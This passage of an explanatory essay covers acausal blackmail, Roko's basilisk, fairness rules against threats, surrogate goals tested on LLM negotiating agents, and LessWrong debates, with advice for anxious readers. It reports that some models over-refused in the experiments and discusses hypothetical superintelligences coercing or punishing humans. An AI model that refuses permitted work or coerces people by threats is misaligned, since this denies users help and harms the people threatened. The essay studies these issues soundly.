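A player who rejected every unfair demand would also remove the incentive to make one, but she would get nothing whenever someone made one anyway. Under Yudkowsky's rule, she still gets something on average. He had earlier written fiction in which children learn the rule by dividing 12 sweets. They lower the probability of accepting a little further as a demand becomes more unfair, so that greedier players do worse than slightly greedy ones. They don't mean a rejection as punishment, because the other child may have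 made an honest mistake about what was fair.

Mikhail Samin extended the rule to threats, using a game of Chicken with these payoffs, the target's first in each pair:

| | Opponent swerves | Opponent goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Target swerves | (0, 0) | (−1, 5) |
| Target goes straight | (5, −1) | (−100, −100) |

Samin took the fair outcome to be a coin toss that decides who swerves. Each player then gets 5 half the time and −1 half the time, an average of 2. If the opponent instead commits to going straight, the target swerves with 97% probability. The opponent then averages 0.97 × 5 + 0.03 × (−100) = 1.85, which is less than it would get by accepting the coin toss.

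It is useful to compare this with the two simpler policies against an opponent that has already committed itself:

| Target's policy | Opponent's average | Target's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 5 | −1 |
| Swerve 97% of the time | 1.85 | −3.97 |
| Never swerve | −100 | −100 |

The mixed policy removes the opponent's profit, and the two players crash 3% of the time instead of every time. Samin would respond the same way to a stone with "Threat" written on it, even though a stone cannot be deterred. FDT, by contrast, would give in to a blackmailer that really was unresponsive. Samin ignores what is inside the opponent because people will then throw fewer such stones.

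However, the margin of safety is thin. The opponent gets 1.85 by threatening, which is worse than the coin toss but better than the 0 it would get if both swerved. If it doesn't expect the target to agree to a coin toss, it may still prefer to threaten. To deter that opponent, the target would have to swerve less than 95.2% of the time.

The rule also helps Armstrong's countess. The baron profits on average from threatening her only if she pays more than 10/11 of the time, so if she pays 90% of the time, he loses an average of 1 unit. If he threatens her anyway, she loses an average of 19 units, compared with 100 if she always refuses.

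She can pay that often without making the threat profitable only because the baron would suffer so much from carrying it out. If a distant mind would gain 1,000 from compliance and lose only 1 by carrying out its threat, the target could give in no more than once in 1,001 cases without making the threat profitable. Partial resistance is almost the same as refusal when the threatener loses so little by punishing. Samin also advised a target who knows nothing about the other agent's payoffs not to give in. Most people are in that position with a distant superintelligence, so for them the rule gives the same advice Yudkowsky gave in 2010.

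### Who decides what is fair

All these probabilities depend on what the target considers fair. If the two AI systems in the earlier example followed Yudkowsky's rule, the one that considered 5 units each fair would accept the demand for 6.67 just under 75% of the time. Negotiations would then fail about a quarter of the time instead of always. The rule limits the damage from an honest disagreement about what is fair, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

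A deliberate disagreement is harder to deal with. One critic described an opponent that punishes the target according to how far her idea of fairness is from its own. Her rule was supposed to give the opponent an incentive to be fair, but now the opponent is giving her an incentive to change her standard. The critic saw no neutral reason for one attempt to prevail over the other, and thought the result might depend on what each mind happened to believe early in its development.

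Yudkowsky denied that capable agents would try to outdo each other by being one step more sophisticated. He said that against an opponent stupid enough to try, he would refuse every offer below $9, and no strategy it chose would change his mind. The critic replied that Yudkowsky would also lose by refusing, and asked why most superintelligences should share his sense of how to play. In games where the players' positions differ, several divisions can seem natural.

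Wei Dai was also unconvinced. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's treatment of one game into a general decision theory. He suggested that agents may be able to do no better than race as cleverly as possible, or mix racing with cooperation. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he could not resolve. He said he had been describing properties a solution should have and had no method for deriving one.

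Blackmail is not necessarily an easier case than dividing money. The fair outcome is that nobody makes a threat, but to know what that outcome is worth to each side, the target must know what would have happened otherwise, and people had failed to agree on that baseline in 2010.

### A rule against inverting values

Yudkowsky did not want resistance to turn into retaliation. An agent that works out what its target values can make an especially severe threat to bring about the opposite. Yudkowsky called this inverting a utility function, which is the measure of how much an agent values each possible outcome. He said he does not look for ways to do this to agents that make unfair demands, and is not "locked into warfare" with them.

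He also guessed at a commandment that children would learn in dath ilan, the fictional society where he set many of his ideas about cooperation. It tells them to destroy all agents that invert others' values, but not to invert those agents' values in return. He reasoned that nobody should want reality to fill up with such agents. If everyone answered these threats in kind, even the defenders would work out how to do what others most want to avoid.

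Destroying an agent for adopting a certain type of policy resembles what Armstrong's archduke does to protect the countess. The target of a distant blackmailer cannot do this because she has no power over the blackmailer. She can still follow the second half of the commandment by not making such threats herself. The commandment does not cover all threats, since someone who demands $6 instead of $5 is not inverting anyone's values.

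### When binding commitments change a game

Kokotajlo's argument raises the question of which situations are open to this kind of commitment. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, studied irrevocable commitments that can depend on other players' commitments. They had in mind smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain and whose contents are usually public.

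In the simplest example, one player has a coin and can give it to a second player, who can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitments, the first player keeps the coin, because the second would never carry out a threat of annihilation. If the second player can commit to triggering annihilation unless he receives the coin, the first player hands it over. But if the first player can commit before he does to keeping the coin whatever he does, he has no reason to make the threat.

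Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can make such commitments, whatever order they commit in. For example, a game is resilient if its ordinary equilibrium is every player's favourite outcome. When two players take turns and can see every move, the player who commits first can force an outcome on the other if he can also bring about something the other likes less. There is an efficient method for checking whether these two-player games are resilient, but with more players or hidden information the problem becomes computationally intractable in general.

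Landis and Schwartzbach compared two slightly different systems that hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete, and found that only one was resilient. In the other, the seller could use a commitment to make the buyer dispute the delivery of an item she had received, and so lose her deposit. They also proved that a game that is resilient when a certain number of players can commit remains resilient when fewer can.

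Their results suggest that designers could sometimes remove the opportunity for blackmail instead of relying on the target's resolve. However, the players in these games commit in turn, and each can read the earlier commitments. Agents that have no contact might commit without knowing what the others have committed to.

### Commitments that stay open to new considerations

An agent could try to get the benefits of committing early without being stuck with its early mistakes. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) proposed that a reasoner think briefly, then choose a policy for using whatever it learns by thinking longer. In the problem "agent simulates predictor", the early reasoner does not yet know the prediction, so it can see that a policy of taking one box would lead the predictor to fill the box. The agent later learns what the predictor did, but follows its policy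 and takes one box anyway. This works if the predictor has enough computing power to reproduce the agent's early reasoning.

Demski called the method a dirty trick because it does not determine how long the early stage should last. If the stage is too short, the agent chooses a policy while its beliefs are still chaotic, and if it is too long, the agent already knows the things it was supposed to ignore. A commenter pointed out that an AI ignoring too little may miss chances to cooperate with distant agents, while one ignoring too much may hand control to beings that humans don't think exist.

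Others suggested building exceptions into the commitment. An agent might commit to following a bargaining rule unless its counterpart gives it convincing reasons not to, and leave that judgement to a part of its mind that considers what is fair rather than what would benefit the agent most. Kokotajlo warned that without this separation, a cowardly agent thinking up exceptions might realise that a certain type of blackmailer would threaten it regardless, and make an exception for that type. It would then have given in while believing it was only refining its policy.

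Kokotajlo suggested that an AI start with a modest commitment to keep thinking, but not in detail about what hostile agents were likely to commit to, until it had found a bargaining strategy with good properties. Yudkowsky had given Roko nearly the same advice in 2010. In a commitment race, however, the restriction is meant to stop the AI from adapting to a bully before it has learned how to respond.

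Kokotajlo came to expect that agents worthy of being called rational would handle these situations better than people do, although he still treated the problem as one of his main priorities. A sceptic replied that a policy of resisting exploitation is only reliable if exploiters adjust to it, and that they might have the same motive as everyone else not to. Kokotajlo agreed that an agent that never gives in can still get hurt. The sceptic thought it more promising to let smarter AIs choose the bargaining strategy, and to set up safeguards beforehand to limit the harm if bargaining failed.

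### Surrogate goals

One such safeguard gives an AI agent an additional goal for others to threaten. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* tests the idea on ordinary threats. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in a directory. Suppose the owner's AI negotiator treats the company burning its own money as being as bad as the company spending the same amount on rumours. The company can then threaten to burn money instead, with the same chance of getting paid. If the agent refuses and the company carries out the threat, the restaurant is unharmed.

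This leaves the threatener no worse off, unlike a commitment never to give in, so the threatener has less reason to resist the arrangement. No one has to decide what a fair demand would be, either. But the threatener has to believe that the agent really cares about the surrogate goal. The threatener also has no reason to switch to the harmless threat if both threats work equally well. The agent's owner could give it one by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats.

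The experiments used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat that the agent should ignore. The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat and measured whether a model with the surrogate goal gave in to money-burning threats as often as the original model gave in to ordinary ones. They compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
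- Fine-tuning trained the model on examples of the desired responses.
- A three-step procedure asked the model to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. Each step took place in a separate context, so the model did not know about the surrogate goal when it made its decision.
- A variant of that procedure used a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

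Fine-tuning matched the original responses most closely, with the three-step procedure a close second and the simple prompt far behind. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 test scenarios where money might burn but nobody made a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5% if the model could reason step by step, and by more than 10% if it could not. The simple prompt also made one model, Claude 3 Opus, do much worse on tests of general ability, mostly because the model refused to answer more often.

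These results come from models that were old by 2026, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also refused so many translation requests that the three-step procedure produced usable responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Some models initially seemed inclined never to give in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to write more elaborate prompts to get behaviour varied and sensible enough to test.

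If an agent has a surrogate goal, the threatener carries out something harmless when their commitments collide. Neither a policy of refusal nor Yudkowsky's probabilities can make that outcome safe. A surrogate goal does not make the agent harder to blackmail, since an agent that would have handed over the money before still will.

Surrogate goals could in principle work against acausal blackmail, because a distant mind that knew an AI well enough to threaten it would presumably also know about its surrogate goal. The AI would have to care about a substitute that the distant mind could carry out at least as easily as the original threat, and its designers would have to choose that substitute without knowing who might make the threat. The experiments covered only threats with an obvious harmless substitute and agents that could only choose whether to give in.

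## Objections to ignoring acausal threats and the replies, 2023 to 2026

Partial resistance and surrogate goals are tools for people who design AI systems. Someone worried by what she has read about acausal blackmail just wants to know whether she can safely ignore it. Andrew Critch gave a reassuring answer in *Acausal normalcy* (2023), but LessWrong users were still arguing in 2026 over whether his answer, or any other, was good enough.

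### Short proofs and many parties

Critch had proved theorems about when acausal trade is feasible. He believed no idea about it would turn out to be seriously dangerous to know, as long as people reasoned about it clearly and carefully. A few people had told him that thinking about the subject had harmed the mental health of people they knew. He blamed the usual presentation, which focuses on the worst deal one powerful stranger might impose.

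Critch thought that civilisations could reach agreements through short arguments instead of simulating each other. For example, humans might make some beautiful paperclips in return for aliens giving some animals happy lives. He recommended Payor's lemma, which is related to Löb's theorem and has a six-line proof.

Let x be the statement that everyone keeps to a certain norm. Suppose that everyone will keep to it if they can prove that a proof of x would be enough to make x true. The lemma then shows that they all do:

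1. If there is a proof of x, there is also a proof of the weaker statement "if x is provable, then x is true".
2. A proof of that weaker statement is all that anyone was waiting for, so everyone keeps to the norm, and x is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together prove that if x is provable, then x is true.
4. Everyone can find this proof, so everyone keeps to the norm.

The lemma doesn't require any party to simulate another, and x can be a statement about any number of parties. But it applies equally to good and bad norms, so Critch needed other reasons to expect good ones.

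He also thought that one-to-one deals were an inefficient way to trade. A civilisation could instead work out what many others would value and provide it, giving them all a reason to reward it. Together, civilisations could decide what to tolerate and refuse certain kinds of trade, as states do in an embargo. A blackmailer in what Critch calls an acausal society would have to consider how everyone else might respond to its policy, whereas the countess in Armstrong's model faces the baron alone unless her brother steps in.

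### Why norms against coercion might arise

Critch thought that norms about respecting boundaries, such as skin, fences, firewalls and national borders, were the most likely to be widespread. Respecting a boundary means getting consent from whoever is on the other side before crossing it. He contrasted "You should get my consent before entering my home" with a rule that people should look up each season's fashions and copy them. A boundary exists whether or not anyone cares about it, so a mind that thinks about the consent rule can easily imagine many others thinking about it too. This makes the rule a natural Schelling point, an answer that people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

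Critch suggested that civilisations should get each other's consent before filling each other's surroundings with copies of themselves. He did not derive a rule against blackmail, but one would fit, since a threat is a way of controlling what happens on the other side of a boundary without consent. A LessWrong commenter later argued more directly that a society that bargained well would have reason to forbid extortion, because carrying out threats leaves the parties as a group worse off than they could be.

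One reader asked why civilisations would need norms at all, when they could combine everything they valued into a single utility function. Critch replied that they would first have to agree on how to combine their values, and on what to do about a party that had exaggerated its preferences to get a larger share. He thought these were already questions about boundaries.

The same reader pointed out that if most young civilisations lose control of their AI, most members of this society may be AIs that nobody intended to create, which makes its norms harder to guess. A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* noted that searching for proofs is intractable in practice, and that nobody knows how to extend the results about FairBots far beyond the prisoner's dilemma. The reviewer added that the norms might depend on facts humans have not discovered. For example, most civilisations might hate logarithmic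 spirals for a reason nobody on Earth could guess.

Critch said that these norms are not laws of physics, and he strongly suspected that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them. His argument gives some reason to expect blackmail to be unpopular among distant minds, but he did not claim that it would never happen.

### Whether a crude model is enough

In a LessWrong thread active in January 2026, the user Horosphere asked for one clear argument that acausal extortion does not work. None of the answers seemed strong enough. That April, Horosphere collected them, with objections to each, in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* (2026). The post addressed people who were already worried and concluded that they would do better to give in than to ignore the threat. The replies were mostly sceptical.

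Several replies relied on Yudkowsky's point that a human cannot tell a real policy from a bluff, so a blackmailer has no reason to follow through. One participant in the thread explained that worrying about a superintelligence for a long time is not the same as modelling it. Modelling it would mean doing mathematics about a particular design, in a calculation that included what the AI knew about the target's ability to predict it.

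Horosphere objected that a person might not need such an accurate model, because most of what goes on in a superintelligence has no bearing on whether it would punish a refusal, and a human can follow the short argument that it would. Critch's norms also require only a simple understanding of very complicated minds. Horosphere recalled that Yudkowsky had thought it rational to cooperate with a paperclip maximizer from another universe in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

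The objection is right that a person could know one fact about a mind without being able to simulate it. But understanding a short argument does not show that any real AI acts on it, because a rational AI with the same payoffs might or might not carry out its threat.

The AI could also take advantage of the argument's simplicity by working through the same few steps in a sealed-off part of its mind, concluding there that it ought to punish people, and then ignoring the conclusion. Horosphere answered that, on a logical decision theory, the same reasoning determines both what the human concludes and what the AI does, so if the AI can discard the reasoning, the human was wrong to accept it. She may have been wrong, but she has no way of finding out. She would make the same choice in either case, so the AI can get the same thing from her without punishing anyone. The comparison with a prisoner's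 dilemma does not help either, because there each player wants the other to understand them.

Horosphere also suggested that an AI could save resources by following through on its threat in only a few possible worlds, chosen at random. But this would make punishment less likely to the same degree. And even a very small amount of resources is not worth spending to influence someone whose choice does not depend on the policy.

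### Small probabilities and enormous harms

Many participants compared the worry to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks Pascal for his money and promises to repay him by magic with an astronomically long and happy life. Pascal does not believe this, but the reward is so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. One commenter replied that a stranger with magic powers might just as well curse Pascal for paying, and that the two possibilities cancel out.

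Horosphere saw an important difference between the cases. Nobody has a reason to expect a wizard, but many people expect someone on Earth to build a superintelligent AI, perhaps within a few decades, and such an AI would presumably want to exist. Horosphere thought that responding to the threat probably changed the chance of something terrible by more than 1 in 1,000. Another participant's best guess was 1 in 10 billion, because several unlikely things would all have to be true:

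- Enough information about the person survives for an AI to recreate her.
- The AI thinks that doing so is worthwhile.
- It prefers punishing her for her past choices to any other use it could make of the simulation.
- It is willing to punish someone who can no longer affect anything.
- No other powerful mind stops it.

A third participant estimated that one person makes up less than 1 in 10^100 of the minds a distant agent might consider. Such widely differing estimates suggest that none of them was based on measurement.

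The disagreement can be stated more exactly, though nobody in the thread did so. Let d be the amount by which giving in reduces the chance of punishment, H the harm from being punished, and K the cost of giving in. Giving in is worthwhile only if

d × H > K

If K is 1, H has to be greater than 1,000 when d is 1 in 1,000, and greater than 10 billion when d is 1 in 10 billion. A reader of *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* reminded Horosphere that an outcome must be likely enough as well as bad enough. But if H has no upper limit, some punishment will be bad enough for any value of d above zero, so quoting ever smaller probabilities cannot settle the matter. A good reply has to show that d is zero, or that nobody knows whether it is positive or negative.

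One participant said someone had earlier asked Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, whether a superintelligence could push the relevant probability below about 1 in 10^24. Soares reportedly answered, "Flatly: yes." The participant reasoned that a superintelligence would know that the person could not tell what it would do. If that is correct, her choice gives it no reason to punish her, and d is zero.

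Any argument about superintelligences might contain a mistake, and the chance of one is surely greater than 1 in 10^24. But if the argument for ignoring their threats is mistaken, it does not follow that giving in would help. A person's choice might matter in some way that nobody has thought of, and then she would not know which choice was dangerous. The objection about small probabilities works only if she has a reason to think that obeying is safer than refusing.

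Another commenter advised falling back on common sense when an abstract argument is hard to evaluate, because anxiety can make a frightening conclusion feel more plausible than it is. Horosphere answered that common sense is often wrong about things humans did not evolve to deal with. That is true, but a person who obeys any threat that is terrible enough has the worse problem of never being able to stop, because someone can always imagine a more terrible threat.

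### Rival blackmailers

The LessWrong user Interstice argued that a person would not know which AI to obey. One possible AI might punish people who did not help create it, while its enemy might punish those who did. Anything that makes one AI more likely to exist makes some other AI less likely.

Horosphere did not think these possibilities cancelled out. Far more people have heard of Roko's version than of any rival, so it might be a Schelling point for AIs as well. An AI is also more likely to want to exist than not to. And although nobody can predict the moves of a strong chess program, anyone who knows the rules can predict that it will usually give up a pawn before a queen.

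Interstice replied that people understand chess well and have watched many games, but have no comparable knowledge of how superintelligences would bargain. How well known an idea is among humans also has very little influence on which AI they build. If only one AI could ever exist, it would have no reason to threaten anyone, and if several could, a person would have to choose between them.

Horosphere replied that the AIs might cooperate. People developed logical decision theories partly to solve coordination problems, so superintelligences that followed them could presumably agree on a common policy towards humans. Interstice doubted that AIs indifferent to humans would be natural allies, since they would probably differ from each other as much as from an AI that cared about people. AIs with roughly human values might even be the largest group, because successful attempts to give an AI such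 values would produce similar results, while failed attempts would produce widely varying ones. Neither had evidence about which coalitions would form.

Interstice's reply works even if the possibilities do not cancel exactly. A threat benefits a blackmailer only if the people who give in do what it wants. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that compliance is worth 1,000 to the blackmailer, that it loses 1 by having a policy of following through, and that really having that policy makes a target 10 percentage points more likely to give in. The blackmailer then gains 100 on average from the policy, which is more than it loses. But if people who give in have only a vague idea of what it wants, they might help it 50.1% of the time and set it back by the same amount the other 49.9%. Compliance is then worth only 2 on average, and the blackmailer gains 0.2 from the policy, which is less than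 it loses.

In an earlier LessWrong exchange, another worried user had reasoned from the idea of rival blackmailers that if every possible demand has some distant mind behind it, a person might be punished whatever she did. A commenter replied that nobody can coerce her into meeting a demand she does not know about. The user answered that the particular demand was irrelevant, because merely understanding how such threats work might be dangerous. But a blackmailer punishes people to influence them, and it cannot influence someone by punishing her for failing to guess what it wants.

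### Minds that the norms might leave out

Even if superintelligences have norms against coercion, the norms might protect only superintelligences. Horosphere compared this to the way humans treat animals. People recognise that animals can suffer but exclude them from bargaining because animals cannot take part. Superintelligences might exclude humans on similar grounds. The reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* had raised the same possibility, and added that humans' treatment of animals might already count against humans.

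Critch returned to shared norms in February 2026 with *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, which is about the moral verdicts a very diverse population of intelligent beings would converge on if each were trying to give the same answer as the rest. A reader objected that the result depends on which question is asked. A civilisation that steals from outsiders might agree that stealing is bad in general, but find it more natural to ask separately about stealing from its own members and from others. The same could be true of a norm against coercion.

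One reply is that a simple norm covering everyone is a more obvious Schelling point than one with exceptions. Another is that any mind that excludes its inferiors has to worry that it is inferior to some other mind. Horosphere discusses both replies and finds neither decisive, since simplicity is not all that matters and an AI might be confident that it has no superior. Horosphere also considers whether friendly superintelligences might punish a blackmailer, but suggests that they could be outnumbered or too far away.

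Horosphere's objection succeeds against anyone who relies on the norms alone, but it does not make blackmail more likely to work. Humans harm animals for food or convenience, not to punish them for failing to predict human policies. An animal can learn to fear a stick it has seen, but a distant superintelligence cannot show humans its means of punishment. If humans are too simple to take part in acausal bargaining, they may also be too simple to be threatened acausally. A superintelligence not bound by any norm might still harm people for other reasons, but ignoring its threats would not make that more likely.

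### Whether it can be too late to refuse

The usual advice is to resolve in advance not to give in. Horosphere worried that this advice comes too late for someone who has already thought about the threat in depth. In a later comment, Horosphere described dismissing the idea at first, because punishment would come too late to change anything, and then finding that it made sense after learning about functional decision theory. By this account, Horosphere never had the chance to avoid learning about the idea while knowing the danger.

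One participant in the thread replied that whether acausal extortion works is a choice rather than a fact to discover. A person can act on thoughts about extortion, which helps create an incentive for it, or decline to. Horosphere asked whether everyone always has that option.

A person who has already thought about a blackmailer can still refuse to act on its threat, and the blackmailer gains from what she does, not from what she has thought. It gains no more from someone who refuses after a year of worry than from someone who refuses on the first day. Participants in the March 2010 discussion had largely agreed that timing matters little for a general policy, and "I do not act on threats from imagined minds" is a general policy. Interstice gave another reason to adopt it now, comparing giving in to paying the danegeld, the tribute that English kings paid to Viking raiders, who then came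 back for more. A person known to obey one imagined blackmailer would be a more attractive target for others.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* cites the number of people who find the idea disturbing as evidence that a blackmailer's policy would succeed. But people can be disturbed by a threat without obeying it. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* made the related point that understanding a decision theory, even very well, is different from being an agent that runs on it, so nobody becomes open to blackmail by reading about functional decision theory.

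Some worried readers have doubted that a human can be certain of never giving in, but certainty isn't necessary. If a person has a small chance of giving in, and that chance is the same whether the threat is real or a bluff, the blackmailer still gains nothing by making the threat real.

### What ignorance can establish

Horosphere complained that about 90% of the answers in the thread repeated the same argument from ignorance, and some of them did. If nobody knows what superintelligences would want, then nobody knows that they would not want to blackmail people. This ignorance is a reason to distrust a frightening prediction, but it cannot show that the prediction is false.

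The target's own ignorance is different because it affects the blackmailer's incentives. A criminal has no reason to send written threats to a shopkeeper who cannot read. Similarly, a superintelligence gains nothing by carrying out a threat if the target cannot tell it from a bluff or does not know what it demands. This argument assumes that the superintelligence punishes people only to influence them, and someone who claims to know nothing about such minds cannot rely on that assumption. But the threat depends on the same assumption, because giving in would not protect the target if the AI would punish her for some other reason.

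Tailcalled, another participant, gave a reply that relies much less on ignorance. An AI that starts out following causal decision theory (CDT) would have a reason to become an agent that makes acausal deals, but only deals that begin after the change. By CDT's standards, it gains nothing from a policy of punishing people for what they did before it existed. Horosphere answered that an AI might already follow a theory like timeless decision theory (TDT) by the time it became superintelligent, or might come to care about how many possible worlds contain it. Tailcalled replied that an agent can learn about TDT without adopting it, and did not expect an AI to reason this way unless someone had designed it to. This argument is substantial, but it depends on how people build AI systems, which the two could not settle.

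### Advice for people who are worried

Long exchanges like these seldom reassure the people who start them. Raemon, the LessWrong moderator who wrote *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, reported that roughly once a month a new user wrote to the site worried about Roko's idea or something similar. In Raemon's experience, no explanation was ever quite enough, because the person could always suspect they had misunderstood it.

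Raemon therefore suggested that people who had been distressed for more than a week consider why they were thinking about the subject. They might be responding sensibly to an important question, or they might simply find it interesting. But a frightening puzzle might also have set off a spiral of anxiety that no longer had much to do with finding the answer, or they might have been anxious for an unrelated reason and settled on this as the explanation. He thought one of the last two was more likely for someone in distress, though he acknowledged that this is hard to judge from the inside.

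He recommended that such people find something else interesting to think about, so that the spiral could wind down, and start with as little as a ten-minute walk if they struggled to exercise. He guessed that depression or anxiety that needed medical attention contributed to more than 30% of cases lasting over a month. A commenter added that a therapist can help someone who is anxious about acausal trade without understanding it.

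Raemon said these were first guesses. He had not seen anyone go from very worried to not worried, and he asked readers who had done so to describe what helped. But he knew roughly a hundred people who took acausal trade seriously and were not troubled by it. Some worked on AI alignment, and others had ordinary jobs, went hiking or made music.

For people whose thoughts kept returning to the subject, he suggested reading Critch and asking what a healthy acausal society would do. But one commenter, who had been thinking about acausal extortion for about ten months, found Critch's idea slightly more frightening than what came before, because it meant that minds could influence each other without resource-intensive simulations. The commenter already thought it sensible to ignore these ideas and was looking for a way to let go of them.

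### Whether not thinking about it is reasonable

Raemon acknowledged that advice like "try not to think about X" is hard to follow. Yudkowsky's 2010 advice is less demanding because he warned only against detailed modelling, which nobody does by accident. A person whose unwelcome thoughts keep returning does not need to fight them to be safe.

Declining to examine an argument can still look like bad epistemic practice, since people also avoid arguments that threaten their false beliefs. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* objected that making "moving on" the goal is a way of not taking a question seriously. He expected worried readers to resent the suggestion unless it rested on an argument about the threat itself. But he also thought moving on was often right. Many questions would matter a great deal if anyone could make progress on them, and nobody can work on all of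 them. Someone can put one aside for this reason without pretending to know the answer.

Raemon admitted he had no general test for telling a fixation from a sensible response to something frightening. He believed AI was at least moderately likely to kill everyone this century, and thought people should face that possibility, perhaps grieve, and then decide what to do. He said the arguments for that danger and the arguments for acausal extortion probably look equally bewildering to a newcomer.

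Secrecy makes the matter harder to judge. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* raises the possibility that Yudkowsky mentioned undisclosed obstacles to such blackmail only to reassure people. There is no evidence of this, but an argument that nobody else can examine should carry little weight with an undecided reader. Critch drew the opposite complaint for publishing *Acausal normalcy*, when a commenter asked whether he had first checked with other researchers that open discussion would do more good than harm.

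A reader of Horosphere's post proposed writing a simple program that concludes a distant agent is blackmailing it, then checking whether each step of its reasoning is valid. The reader thought this was work for specialists and that anyone else preoccupied with the subject was using their time poorly. Horosphere had not tried to reason through explicit cases, partly because no single possible world could settle the matter and partly to avoid becoming more entangled. But such a program, like Armstrong's baron, doesn't model a real superintelligence, so people can study how these threats would work, and where the reasoning fails, without modelling any mind that might make one.
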